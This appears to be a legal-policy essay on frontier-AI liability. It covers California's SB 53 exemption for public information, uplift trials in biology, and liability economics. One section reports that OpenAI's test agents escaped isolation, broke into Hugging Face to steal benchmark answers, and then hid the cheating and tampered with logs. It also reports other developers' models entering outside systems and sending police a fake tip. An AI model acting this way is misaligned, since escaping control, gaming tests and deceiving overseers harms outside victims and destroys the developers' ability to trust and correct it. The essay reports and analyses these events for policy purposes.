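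Joshi's version is harder to prove because nobody at OpenAI is known to have reviewed Ikner's chats, so she has to show that a reasonable system would have flagged them. Reason magazine points out that each question had an innocent explanation, since people who fear school shootings also ask about them. Joshi answers that the questions became alarming in combination. After the Cybertruck explosion, experts told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that ChatGPT cannot itself identify a question as dangerous, so its developers have to build the safeguards. A system that checks each message separately would miss the pattern Joshi describes, but one that reports every lonely student with an interest in crime would overwhelm the police and expose many harmless people.

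### Why a statutory exemption is easier to prove

The exemption in California's SB 53 does not depend on whether a particular attacker would have looked for the public version of the information. A developer can therefore search for a public copy before release to check whether the exemption applies. A jury can judge but-for causation only once there is an attacker whose habits and abilities it can examine.

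The table compares the two tests for a hypothetical attack of a type that the state laws cover. The attack is much larger than the actual shootings, which don't meet the laws' definitions. Even the Tumbler Ridge shooting, which killed or injured 35 people besides the attacker, is below California's threshold of more than 50.

| What the plaintiff or the state objects to | Does public availability defeat but-for causation? | Does SB 53's exemption apply? |
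|---|---|---|
| The model repeated a fact from a web page | Only if this user would have found and used it | Yes |
| The model adapted public facts to the user's plan | Only if the user could have managed without the help | Doubtful, unless a similar adapted version was public |
| The model encouraged the user | No | No, because encouragement is not information |
| The developer did not warn the police | No | No, because the objection is to the developer's silence |

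The consequences also differ, because the exemption only reduces what a developer must disclose, while a developer that defeats causation in a negligence suit owes the victim nothing. If a court applied the statutory test in negligence cases, Corvane would escape liability whenever the software was in a public repository, even if Dunn had only a 45 percent chance of using it successfully. SB 53 gives courts no reason to do this, because it preserves existing rights to sue.

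OpenAI says that Van Rootselaar disliked ChatGPT's newer, more cautious replies, wrote that she would use a different AI model, and then cut her ChatGPT use by more than 90 percent. If she got the same help from a competitor's general-purpose model, OpenAI could use that to argue that its own answers made no difference, but SB 53 would not let it treat that model as a public source.

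## Trials that measure what a model adds to public information

Whether a model gave someone more information than they could have found alone is partly a factual question, and researchers have tested it with volunteers, mostly in biology. In the usual design, one group uses a model and the internet while a control group uses only the internet. The difference between the two groups' results is the model's uplift.

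The state laws that exempt public information from disclosure are based on the assumption that a model adds little danger by repeating what people can already get. In a negligence suit, evidence of uplift could also help a court decide whether the developer owes damages.

### Why the control group needs the internet

Suppose 40 of 100 people with Corvane's model and the internet complete a difficult task, and 36 of 100 people with only the internet do. The model added 4 percentage points to the success rate. If Corvane instead used a control group with no internet, and 5 of 100 succeeded, Corvane would measure a gain of 35 points and might credit the model with all of it, although the internet accounted for 31 points.

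In an early experiment, described in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) asked 17 people to pose as terrorists and spend one to three hours working out how to obtain a historical pandemic virus. All the participants could search the web and use two versions of Meta's Llama 2, the original and one altered to remove its safeguards, so there was no internet-only group for comparison. The original usually refused to help, while the altered version usually complied. Nobody obtained all the necessary information, though one person came close.

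This showed that a model without safeguards is more willing to help, but not that it helps more than a search engine. Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that they had claimed only that a model makes the information quicker to find and easier to understand, not that it was unavailable elsewhere. That is plausible, but it is a claim about uplift, which they could have tested with a control group. They also proposed that developers who release model weights, or fail to secure them, should be liable for harm above a set threshold, whoever causes it.

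Two studies in 2024 included a control group with web access. The survey *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) summarizes both. The research organization RAND compared 15 small teams and found no significant uplift. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on 50 experts and 50 students and found at most a mild effect, which was not statistically significant.

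The right control group depends on the law. California's SB 53 does not count other foundation models as public sources, so a trial meant to support its exemption has to keep the control group away from every chatbot. SB 1047 would have counted small models, so a trial under that bill should have let its control group use them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) instead compares Beam with a similar open model. It found that Beam gave people no more harmful help than the open model did, and the developer rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited". That comparison cannot support an exemption under SB 53, because it does not measure what Beam adds to information on the internet.

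### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest trial in a real laboratory took place in Massachusetts from June to August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. The 76 people in the control group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and scientific papers. They could read online forums but not post questions, and the researchers blocked all known AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. The other 77 had the same internet access plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

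Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks with harmless materials. Three core tasks together resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody gave participants instructions or told them which supplies to use. The researchers announced in advance that their main measure would be the share of each group that completed all three core tasks.

The table gives that result and the result for cell culture, the core task of keeping human cells alive. The risk ratio is the success rate with a model divided by the rate without one, so a ratio of 1 means the two rates were the same.

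| Outcome | With a model | Internet only | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 people) | 6.6% (5 people) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Cell culture, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (1.02 to 1.63) |

The first row shows no benefit from the models, and a developer would quote it, but it is weak evidence that the models made no difference. Only nine people finished the core tasks, and the interval is so wide that the models might have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without a model and 40 percent with one. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

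The secondary results slightly favour the models. People with a model did better on four of the five tasks, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model combining all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers designed that analysis after seeing how few people had finished. They also did not adjust for testing several outcomes, which makes a chance result more likely, so the third row of the table is suggestive rather than conclusive.

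The participants who finished the core tasks had still not built a weapon or obtained their own supplies. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, a companion study of forecasts about the trial, notes that the trial's importance for biosecurity depends on judgments about factors it did not cover. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

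### Why the models helped so little

One explanation is that laboratory work requires manual skill that text cannot teach. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) is a new analysis of the participants' chats and notebooks. It examined a task that required people to choose the right materials from a list before doing anything by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly, but only 12 of them (21 percent) went on to succeed, which made manual skill look like the main obstacle.

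But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. According to their notebooks, only 29 people used a combination and a method that could have worked. Among those 29, the success rate for the manual part rises to 41 percent. Some of the failures therefore came before the manual work began, but this does not prove that better advice would have doubled the number of successes, because the people who chose badly might have failed at the bench anyway.

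A smaller trial, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), compared people using ChatGPT o1 and the internet with people using the internet alone. The group with ChatGPT did somewhat better, but the trial had only ten participants, too few for a statistically significant result. An Anthropic laboratory study with eight people found no evidence of uplift but was also too small to rule it out.

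### Larger effects on a screen

Models have helped more in trials where people only had to answer questions or write code. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised average accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent, a ratio of about 3.4. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio.

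Novices with models beat the control group on seven of the eight sets of problems. The exception was a set for which the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. There, the control group scored 0.582 and the group with models scored 0.534. This suggests that much of a model's value may lie in finding the right source. However, the test was flawed because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

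Anthropic ran its own trials before releasing Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in 2025, using tasks about acquiring biological weapons. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* lists uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Opus 4 result contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply its stricter safety standard, AI Safety Level 3. That standard is for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain such weapons. Anthropic adopted it for Opus 4 as a precaution and released Sonnet 4 under a lower standard.

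These company thresholds have no direct legal force, and SB 53 does not say how much uplift makes a model's contribution "material". Still, a developer that tightens its safeguards because of an uplift trial would find it harder to argue in court that the model added nothing to what was already online.

### What an average proves about one attacker

Suppose that someone uses Corvane's model to make a biological weapon, and the victims sue for negligence. They have a trial showing that 10 percent of people like the attacker succeed without the model and 20 percent succeed with it. Of every 20 people who succeed with the model, about 10 would have succeeded anyway. If R is the risk ratio, the chance that a successful attacker owed his success to the model is

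1 − 1/R,

which is 50 percent when R is 2. The victims need more than 50 percent, so they need a ratio above 2.

American courts have used this reasoning in cases about drugs and chemicals. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a case about a morning sickness drug, a federal appeals court applied California law and held that plaintiffs relying on statistics had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk. The court added that a smaller increase could be enough when combined with other evidence about the particular plaintiff.

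The estimate of 1.42 from the Massachusetts laboratory gives a probability of 30 percent, so the victims would lose if they had no other evidence. The top of the range, 2.62, gives 62 percent, and they would win, so the same trial is compatible with either verdict. The accuracy rates on the computer tasks give about 71 percent, but answering a hard question about biology is very different from making a weapon. The formula also does not apply to Anthropic's figure of 2.53 unless that ratio compares how many people succeeded rather than how highly they scored.

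An average can also hide help that some people received. Suppose 10 out of 100 people succeed in each group, so the measured uplift is zero. The model may have had no effect, or it may have caused six people to fail who would have succeeded alone and helped six others succeed who would have failed. Then six of the ten successful users owed their success to the model, even though R is 1. This could realistically have happened with models that gave some participants clear instructions and others the wrong materials. The formula therefore gives a minimum, and Corvane cannot use a result of no average effect to prove that a particular answer made no difference to a particular attacker.

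Negligence law also requires a narrower comparison than most trials make. If the victims argue that Corvane should have fixed a weak filter, the relevant control group has the internet and the model with a working filter. Hong and colleagues turned the filters off for everyone who used a model, so their trial shows little about what a better filter would have prevented. Zhang and colleagues did not remove the safeguards in this way, and 89.6 percent of their participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. This is useful evidence that weak safeguards were foreseeable, but it does not measure what stronger ones would have achieved.

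California judges can exclude expert opinions that rest on speculation or unsound methods. The Massachusetts trial is less open to that challenge than most, because its researchers registered their plan in advance and graded samples without knowing which group had produced them. An opposing expert could still question their decision to lower the pass mark for one task after the trial ended, though they made it before they knew who was in which group. The expert could also question the funding, some of which came from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that was consulted on the design but had no authority over it. A court would probably admit the trial as evidence and let the jury decide how much weight to give these points.

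### Results that expire

A trial of mid-2025 models is suitable evidence in a lawsuit about a mid-2025 model, but much weaker evidence about a model released in late 2026. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes that held participants back, and handle badly written questions better. The researchers expect that future trials could find more uplift, but nobody has yet repeated the laboratory trial to check.

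Older benchmarks have the same weakness. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many biology test questions no longer distinguish between models. Recent models have improved mostly on the difficult questions, which researchers also think matter most for real-world risk. A developer that relies on an old trial is therefore assuming that progress on those questions did not matter.

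Running a new trial before every release is hardly practical. METR (2026), an evaluation group whose staff helped run the Massachusetts trial, said that the trial cost $1.9 million and that four new frontier models came out during it. A frontier developer can easily afford that, but the delay would be significant. METR proposes running large trials about every six months and using quicker tests in between. It accepts that this only works if the developer can still tighten the safeguards after release, which is not possible once people have downloaded the weights.

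### Information and assistance

SB 53's exemption covers "information" that a model outputs, while the law's weapons clause covers "expert-level assistance". Courts usually presume that a legislature means different things by different words, so the state could argue that the exemption does not cover all the help a model gives.

Suppose a beginner's experiment fails and he uploads a photograph of the result. The model tells him the sample is contaminated and he should start again. A textbook may explain how to recognize contamination, but no public source contains a diagnosis of his sample. Corvane could argue that the model only applied a public rule. The state could reply that nobody had published what the user received, as it could about a procedure assembled from public facts.

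Models are getting better at this kind of work. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. The company explained that everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations. A high score on such a benchmark would be evidence that a model can give help that a web page cannot, though it would not show that a novice could use that help.

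The trials give mixed evidence on whether models help more by correcting errors or by finding information. Zhang and colleagues found that the share of answers in which participants corrected a major error rose by 37 percentage points with access to models, while independent research hardly changed. They suggest that correcting errors may explain the improvement better than gathering information. But the interval for that 37-point increase runs from 6 to 67 points, and only 12 percent of participants rated error detection as the most useful help, compared with 25 percent for finding information and 35 percent for explaining concepts. The results for the group that already had the key paper also point toward finding information.

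A third group would help separate the benefit of being given relevant public documents from the benefit of the model's other help. One group would have the internet, the second would have the internet and a folder of the relevant public documents, and the third would have the internet and the model. If 10, 18 and 30 percent of participants succeeded, respectively, the folder would account for 8 points of the model's 20-point gain, and the other 12 would come from explanation, troubleshooting or other help. The exemption might cover the first 8 points but would be much harder to apply to the other 12.

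The federal FRONTIER Act could lead to a different result, because its weapons clause excludes publicly available assistance as well as information. A trial whose control group could use public tutorials, forums and other chatbots would be directly relevant to that clause. Under SB 53, such a trial would mainly help show whether the model materially contributed to the risk.

### The records a developer would need

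A trial cannot by itself prove that SB 53's exemption for publicly available information applies. If a model reveals a secret, that information is not exempt, even if people gain nothing from it because they cannot carry out the next step. Information that a model repeats from a public page is probably exempt, even if it helps people a great deal because they would never have found the page.

To rely on the exemption, Corvane would need to compare particular answers with particular sources. SB 53 does not specify who has the burden of proof. Corvane could argue that the state must prove that the exemption does not apply, because the exemption is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, but courts often place the burden on whoever claims an exception. Corvane would be safer keeping records that could meet the burden.

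| What Corvane wants to show | Records that would help |
|---|---|
| The information was already public | Dated copies of the source, made before release, and the searches that found it |
| The public version was substantially similar | The model's complete answers next to the source, including any added explanation or corrections |
| The source was not another foundation model | The source's author and date, preferably from before such models existed |
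| The model added little for people of similar skill | A trial of the same version, with details of its filters, the participants and what the control group could use |
| This user would have succeeded anyway | His chats, searches and notes, and evidence of his skills |

The first three rows concern the exemption, and Corvane could prepare those records for far less than $1.9 million. It cannot compare every possible answer, so it would have to choose the most dangerous subjects and test many versions of each question. A single harmless answer would be weak evidence, because the same model may give more detail when a user asks follow-up questions.

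The last two rows matter more in a lawsuit. Corvane can run the trial in advance, but much of the evidence about the user may be on his own devices. Deleting chats quickly protects users' privacy, but it could destroy the best evidence that an attacker already knew what the model told him.

These records would be dangerous, because a file that matches a model's most harmful answers to their public sources would save an attacker much of the work. Corvane would have to restrict access to the file and ask a court to seal the details, while giving the other side's experts enough information to check the comparison.

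## The 2026 intrusions by AI agents: damage below the thresholds

The exemptions for public information cover what a model tells a user, so they do not help a developer whose AI agent, a model set up to carry out tasks by itself, breaks into someone else's computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did this to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the frontier-AI laws and bills describe this kind of conduct, but the known damage was far below all their thresholds.

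### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment it had tried to isolate from the internet. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that it had disabled some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test answers (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). An unreleased research model was responsible for much of the activity.

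Chris Painter, the president of METR, told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents, of which roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board and about 700 took part in compromising Hugging Face (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The agents also spent days trying to hide that they had cheated.

Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16 without knowing whose model was responsible, and OpenAI said on July 21 that the model was its own. Porcaro cites Reuters reports that OpenAI took nearly a week to notice its role and that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by then. A week after its first statement, OpenAI disclosed breaches of several other services. The data known to have been stolen at that point was fairly harmless.

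The agents may have done more than OpenAI first disclosed. In a September letter to the company, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote that researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had made on an abandoned German website. The letter also cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had given outside auditors data on only one week of the operation.

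Other developers had similar incidents. In late July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during security tests (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, *AI Gone Rogue*, 2026). By September 9 it had disclosed a fourth case. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, August 2026; The Indian Express, September 2026).

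### The right conduct, but too little damage

Nobody has published a full estimate of the losses at Hugging Face. The table is based on the assumptions that they were in the millions of dollars at most and that nobody was hurt.

| Text | Does it cover this kind of conduct? | Was the harm large enough? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Probably, as a crime by a model with little human oversight | No, the threshold is $500 million | No critical harm, but the developer would have had to take care to prevent a larger attack |
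| SB 53 (in force) | Yes, as a cyberattack without human oversight and as an escape from the developer's control | No, the threshold is more than $1 billion | The developer must assess and disclose the risk of a larger attack |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Probably, for the same reasons as SB 53 | No, the threshold is more than $1 billion | The developer would have to disclose the risk and report the loss of control |
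| SB 3444 (stalled bill) | Probably, as a crime by a model acting without human intervention | No, the threshold is $1 billion | No immunity, so Hugging Face could still sue |
| ARCH Act (model bill) | Yes, because it covers any harm that a model causes | No, unless a court found a significant disruption of critical infrastructure | No strict liability for catastrophic harm |

The first three texts concern risk, so developers still have obligations under them even though the damage was small. A developer that tests hacking agents can no longer easily argue that a larger escape is unforeseeable. SB 3444 and the ARCH Act instead depend on harm that has happened.

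The timing of these duties also matters, because the agents escaped before OpenAI had released the research model. SB 1047 required a safety protocol before training, but its later assessment did not apply while a developer was only training or reasonably evaluating the model. California's SB 813, which Newsom signed this year, has a similar gap. It provides for independent organizations to assess frontier models released on the market (LaCasse, 2026, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*). An assessment at release would come too late to prevent an escape during testing.

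### When a developer must report an incident

SB 53 was the only one of the three state disclosure laws in force in July. It requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which must fall into one of four categories:

- unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized;
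- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Deception is the only category that could plausibly cover the Hugging Face intrusion, but it excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI could say that everything happened during a test, but it designed that test to measure hacking, not deception. Painter told the senators that the agents had tried to interfere with logs and disguise how they completed their tasks, which sounds like deceiving the developer. The state would still have to show that this behavior revealed a materially greater risk of a catastrophe. That seems likely for a model that can break into other companies, but SB 53 doesn't define "materially" here either.

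The 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so OpenAI's delay in noticing would not by itself have made a report late. Outsiders cannot easily check whether the company filed one, because SB 53 exempts these reports from public-records requests.

The injury requirement in SB 53 produces odd results. A developer must report an incident in which an escaped agent disables a lift and one passenger breaks a wrist, but not one in which an escaped agent steals $900 million, unless the agent also deceived the developer in the way the law describes.

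The FRONTIER Act's loss-of-control category does not require death or bodily injury, so it fits the July incident much better. SB 1047 would probably have covered the incident too. Its definition of "safety incident" included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told the subcommittee that companies have no legal duty to report when someone hacks their frontier models or an adversary exploits them, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). His claim is slightly too broad, given SB 53, but California does not require a report of stolen weights until somebody is hurt, and by then the thief may have had the model for months.

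### What Hugging Face could sue for

None of these thresholds limits an ordinary lawsuit. Hugging Face does not appear to have sued OpenAI, and the two companies worked together on the cleanup.

A negligence claim would be stronger than Ruiz's claim against Corvane in one respect, because OpenAI ran the agents itself and could not argue that it had no duty to control a criminal user. There is also evidence of carelessness, since OpenAI acknowledged in its technical report that agents had communicated with one another in unexpected ways in May and caused an outage in its internal systems in early July. OpenAI would answer that trouble inside its own network did not mean that the agents would attack another company.

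The larger obstacle is that California negligence law ordinarily does not compensate purely economic loss, and Hugging Face's main costs were probably staff time and investigators. The company could argue that the agents damaged its systems, but courts may not treat copied data as damaged property. A hospital would not face this obstacle if an agent shut down its equipment and patients were hurt.

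Computer-misuse law has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers economic loss, and a victim can sue over losses of $5,000 in a year, compared with SB 1047's threshold of $500 million. But the plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, or knowingly sent something to damage it. If an employee had broken into Hugging Face to help OpenAI do well on a test, a court might attribute the employee's intent to the company. But the law doesn't recognize intent in software, so the plaintiff would need evidence of what OpenAI's staff knew and wanted. The act also bars civil suits for negligent software design.

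The case could therefore depend on what staff knew. In a September letter described in Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026), Senator Josh Hawley called it "reckless" that OpenAI did not act more drastically once researchers knew the agents had gone rogue. A court could find human intent if someone knew the agents were inside another company's systems and let them continue, but probably not if they knew only that the agents were misbehaving inside OpenAI.

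A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. Liu reports that the September 29 suit asks for a court order, not damages, to keep OpenAI and its agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit" but acknowledged that the breach was serious. The law lets the owner or lessee of an affected computer or data sue over damage or loss, so the nonprofit may have trouble showing that it is entitled to sue. It would also have to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly".

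A contract claim avoids both the intent problem and the rule against recovering for economic loss, because a company that breaks a promise usually has to pay even if it was careful. OpenAI publishes models on Hugging Face, so it presumably accepted the site's terms of use. A court would have to decide whether those terms cover agents that got in without using OpenAI's account, and any cap on damages in the terms could limit the claim. A victim that had never dealt with OpenAI would have no contract to enforce.

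### AB 316 and the claim that the AI acted alone

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It applies to civil suits over harm of any size.

Suppose a business asks Corvane's agent to free up storage, and the agent deletes a clinic's patient records. Under AB 316, Corvane cannot escape liability by saying that the agent chose to delete them. It can still argue that it tested the agent properly, that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, or that the business had switched off a safeguard, because the law expressly preserves evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The clinic still has to prove its case, so the law does not create strict liability.

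AB 316 is less useful where the plaintiff must prove intent. Hugging Face might argue that OpenAI is raising the forbidden defense if it says that only the agents chose to break in. OpenAI would reply that computer-misuse law requires the plaintiff to prove intent, so pointing out its absence is not a defense. OpenAI has the better argument, because AB 316 bars a defense but does not establish that OpenAI had the required intent.

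The autonomy defense would have been weak in this case anyway. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at the University of Surrey, says in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that the agent had not run amok: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." OpenAI gave the agents a goal, and they pursued it by cheating. A jury could reasonably find that cheating was a foreseeable way for a hacking test to go wrong.

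### The Senate panel's push for liability

Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on September 30. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined Hawley's invitation. "If you break it, you pay for it," Hawley said. Ohm told the senators that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices might already apply to the developers, but he warned that relying on existing law would produce years of confusing cases. According to LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, he wanted victims to have a clearer right to sue over agents' cyberattacks under the federal hacking law. He also recommended strict liability for serious injuries and deaths.

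The next day Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would impose civil and criminal liability for hacking by agents. According to 葉, an operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking, and a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The bill would let federal and state attorneys general prosecute both, and Murphy said that executives could go to prison.

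Unlike the state laws, the bill has no large-harm threshold. A plaintiff could also rely on what the developer should have known instead of proving that it intended the intrusion. OpenAI knew that its models could hack, because it was measuring how well they could do it, so a case like Hugging Face's would depend on the safeguards.

That is a sensible rule for compensation but a harsh one for criminal punishment. "Should have known" and "reasonable" describe negligence, and criminal law usually requires more than ordinary carelessness for a prison sentence. Two days earlier, Hawley had described a narrower idea that would make developers liable for reckless design, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Requiring recklessness for criminal penalties and negligence for damages would answer most of this objection. Representative Trahan's draft CLAIM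 Act goes further on civil liability and would make developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, Stanciuc reports.

Hawley's position is unusual in his party. President Trump had just obtained safety commitments from AI executives, which he called "morally binding", and most Republicans at the hearing stressed competition with China. The administration became firmer in October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent police a fake tip during testing. The administration's Super Intelligence Force told companies to report incidents promptly and repair any harm, but that warning does not give victims a new legal claim.

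### Where a lower threshold would help

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House in July, shows what lower thresholds might look like. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to shut down or slow a dangerous model. The triggers include 10 deaths or $100 million of economic damage, according to a report posted by Lieu's office. Loss of control is also a trigger by itself. The bill defines it as a risky action that the developer did not intend, according to a Reuters story carried by Carrier Management (2026). The Hugging Face intrusion would probably qualify, and a developer could face penalties of up to $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*.

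The best argument for lower thresholds is that small incidents reveal large risks while there is still time to act. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, called the recent intrusions "our warning shots". Liu reports that Kurt Gaudette of the security firm Dragos told the senators about a hacker who used AI to target the control network of the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. A law limited to casualties and property damage would not cover that attack, although the same attack on a less careful utility might have resembled Dunn's.

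High thresholds also miss damage spread across many victims. Suppose an escaped agent breaks into 2,000 companies and each spends $200,000 on repairs and investigators. The total is

2,000 × $200,000 = $400 million,

which is below the dollar thresholds in all five texts in the table. Each company could sue by itself, but proving what a developer's staff knew might cost more than the $200,000 at stake.

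Opponents argue that more regulation would slow American developers while Chinese developers continued. "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause," said Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let rogue agents operate unchecked. The China argument is much stronger against a pause than against a duty to report an intrusion or pay for the damage.

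A low threshold might flood regulators with trivial reports. The Kill Switch Act's loss-of-control trigger seems especially broad, since agents often do things their developers did not intend. Limiting the trigger to cases where agents enter outside systems or evade shutdown would exclude many minor errors and still cover the Hugging Face intrusion.

A threshold that suits a reporting duty may be too low for a shutdown order or a prison sentence, because a needless report harms a developer far less than either. In an immunity bill such as SB 3444, a threshold as low as the Kill Switch Act's 10 deaths would also take claims away from victims of much smaller disasters.

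## How uncertain liability changes the care developers take

A developer has to choose its precautions before anyone knows how much harm a model will do or what a court will call reasonable. In July, OpenAI's testers had no court ruling on how tightly to isolate a hacking agent. Economists have studied this kind of uncertainty since the 1980s and found that it can lead a company to spend too much or too little on safety, depending on how courts respond to extra care and how much the company can pay in damages.

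### The level of care that costs society least

Economists judge precautions by the total cost of accidents, which is

C + P × H,

where C is the cost of the precautions, P the chance of harm that remains and H the size of the harm. Suppose Corvane can prepare a model for release in three ways, and the harm to prevent is a $2 billion attack.

| Cost of care | Chance of the attack | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
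|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 5% | $100 million | $110 million |
| $40 million | 2% | $40 million | $80 million |
| $60 million | 1.5% | $30 million | $90 million |

Spending $40 million is best for society. Raising spending from $10 million to $40 million costs $30 million and prevents $60 million of expected harm, while spending another $20 million would prevent only $10 million more. A real developer would have to guess these probabilities.

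Corvane, however, will compare its own expected costs. The next table shows the cost of care plus Corvane's expected payments to victims under six rules, in millions of dollars. The figures assume that Corvane pays for all the harm if a court finds it at fault, and they exclude legal fees and damage to its reputation.

| Rule | If it spends 10 | If it spends 40 | If it spends 60 | Corvane's choice |
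|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full strict liability | 110 | 80 | 90 | 40 |
| Negligence, when everyone knows that courts require 40 | 110 | 40 | 60 | 40 |
| Negligence, with a 90%, 60% or 5% chance that a court finds fault | 100 | 64 | 61.5 | 60 |
| Negligence, with a 20%, 10% or 0% chance that a court finds fault | 30 | 44 | 60 | 10 |
| Strict liability, when Corvane has only 500 to pay | 35 | 50 | 67.5 | 10 |
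| A shield against negligence claims | 10 | 40 | 60 | 10 |

Under full strict liability, Corvane pays for all the harm, so its costs match society's. It makes the same choice under a negligence rule with a known standard, because spending $40 million frees it from liability, but the victims then bear the remaining 2 percent risk. Under an unconditional shield, Corvane gains nothing from care and spends the least on it.

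### When nobody knows what a court will require

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, identified two opposite effects of a vague standard. A company has less reason to take care because it may escape liability even if it is careless. But each extra precaution also improves the company's chance of owing nothing, which can lead it to spend more than the precaution is worth to society.

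In Corvane's case, the second effect is stronger if courts are strict. At $40 million of care, Corvane still has a 60 percent chance of losing in court after an attack, so it expects to pay 0.6 × $40 million = $24 million. Spending another $20 million on care lowers that to $1.5 million, which saves Corvane $22.5 million, although society gains only $10 million from the extra care. If courts are lenient, the first effect is stronger. Corvane expects to pay only $20 million after doing the minimum, so it has no reason to spend another $30 million on safety.

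In Calfee and Craswell's model, the balance between the two effects depends on the sign of

(1 − F) × L′ − F′ × L.

L is the expected harm from the company's conduct, and F is the chance that a court holds it liable. L′ and F′ are the rates at which each rises as the company takes more risk, measured at the level of risk that is best for society. If the result is positive, the company takes too much risk, and if it is negative, it takes too little. Developers therefore become more cautious when courts reliably notice and reward extra care, not merely because a law is vague.

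Uncertainty can also cost companies money. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) summarizes a model in which greater uncertainty hurts firms when authorities are more likely to pursue larger violations. An attorney general would probably enforce a frontier-AI law that way.

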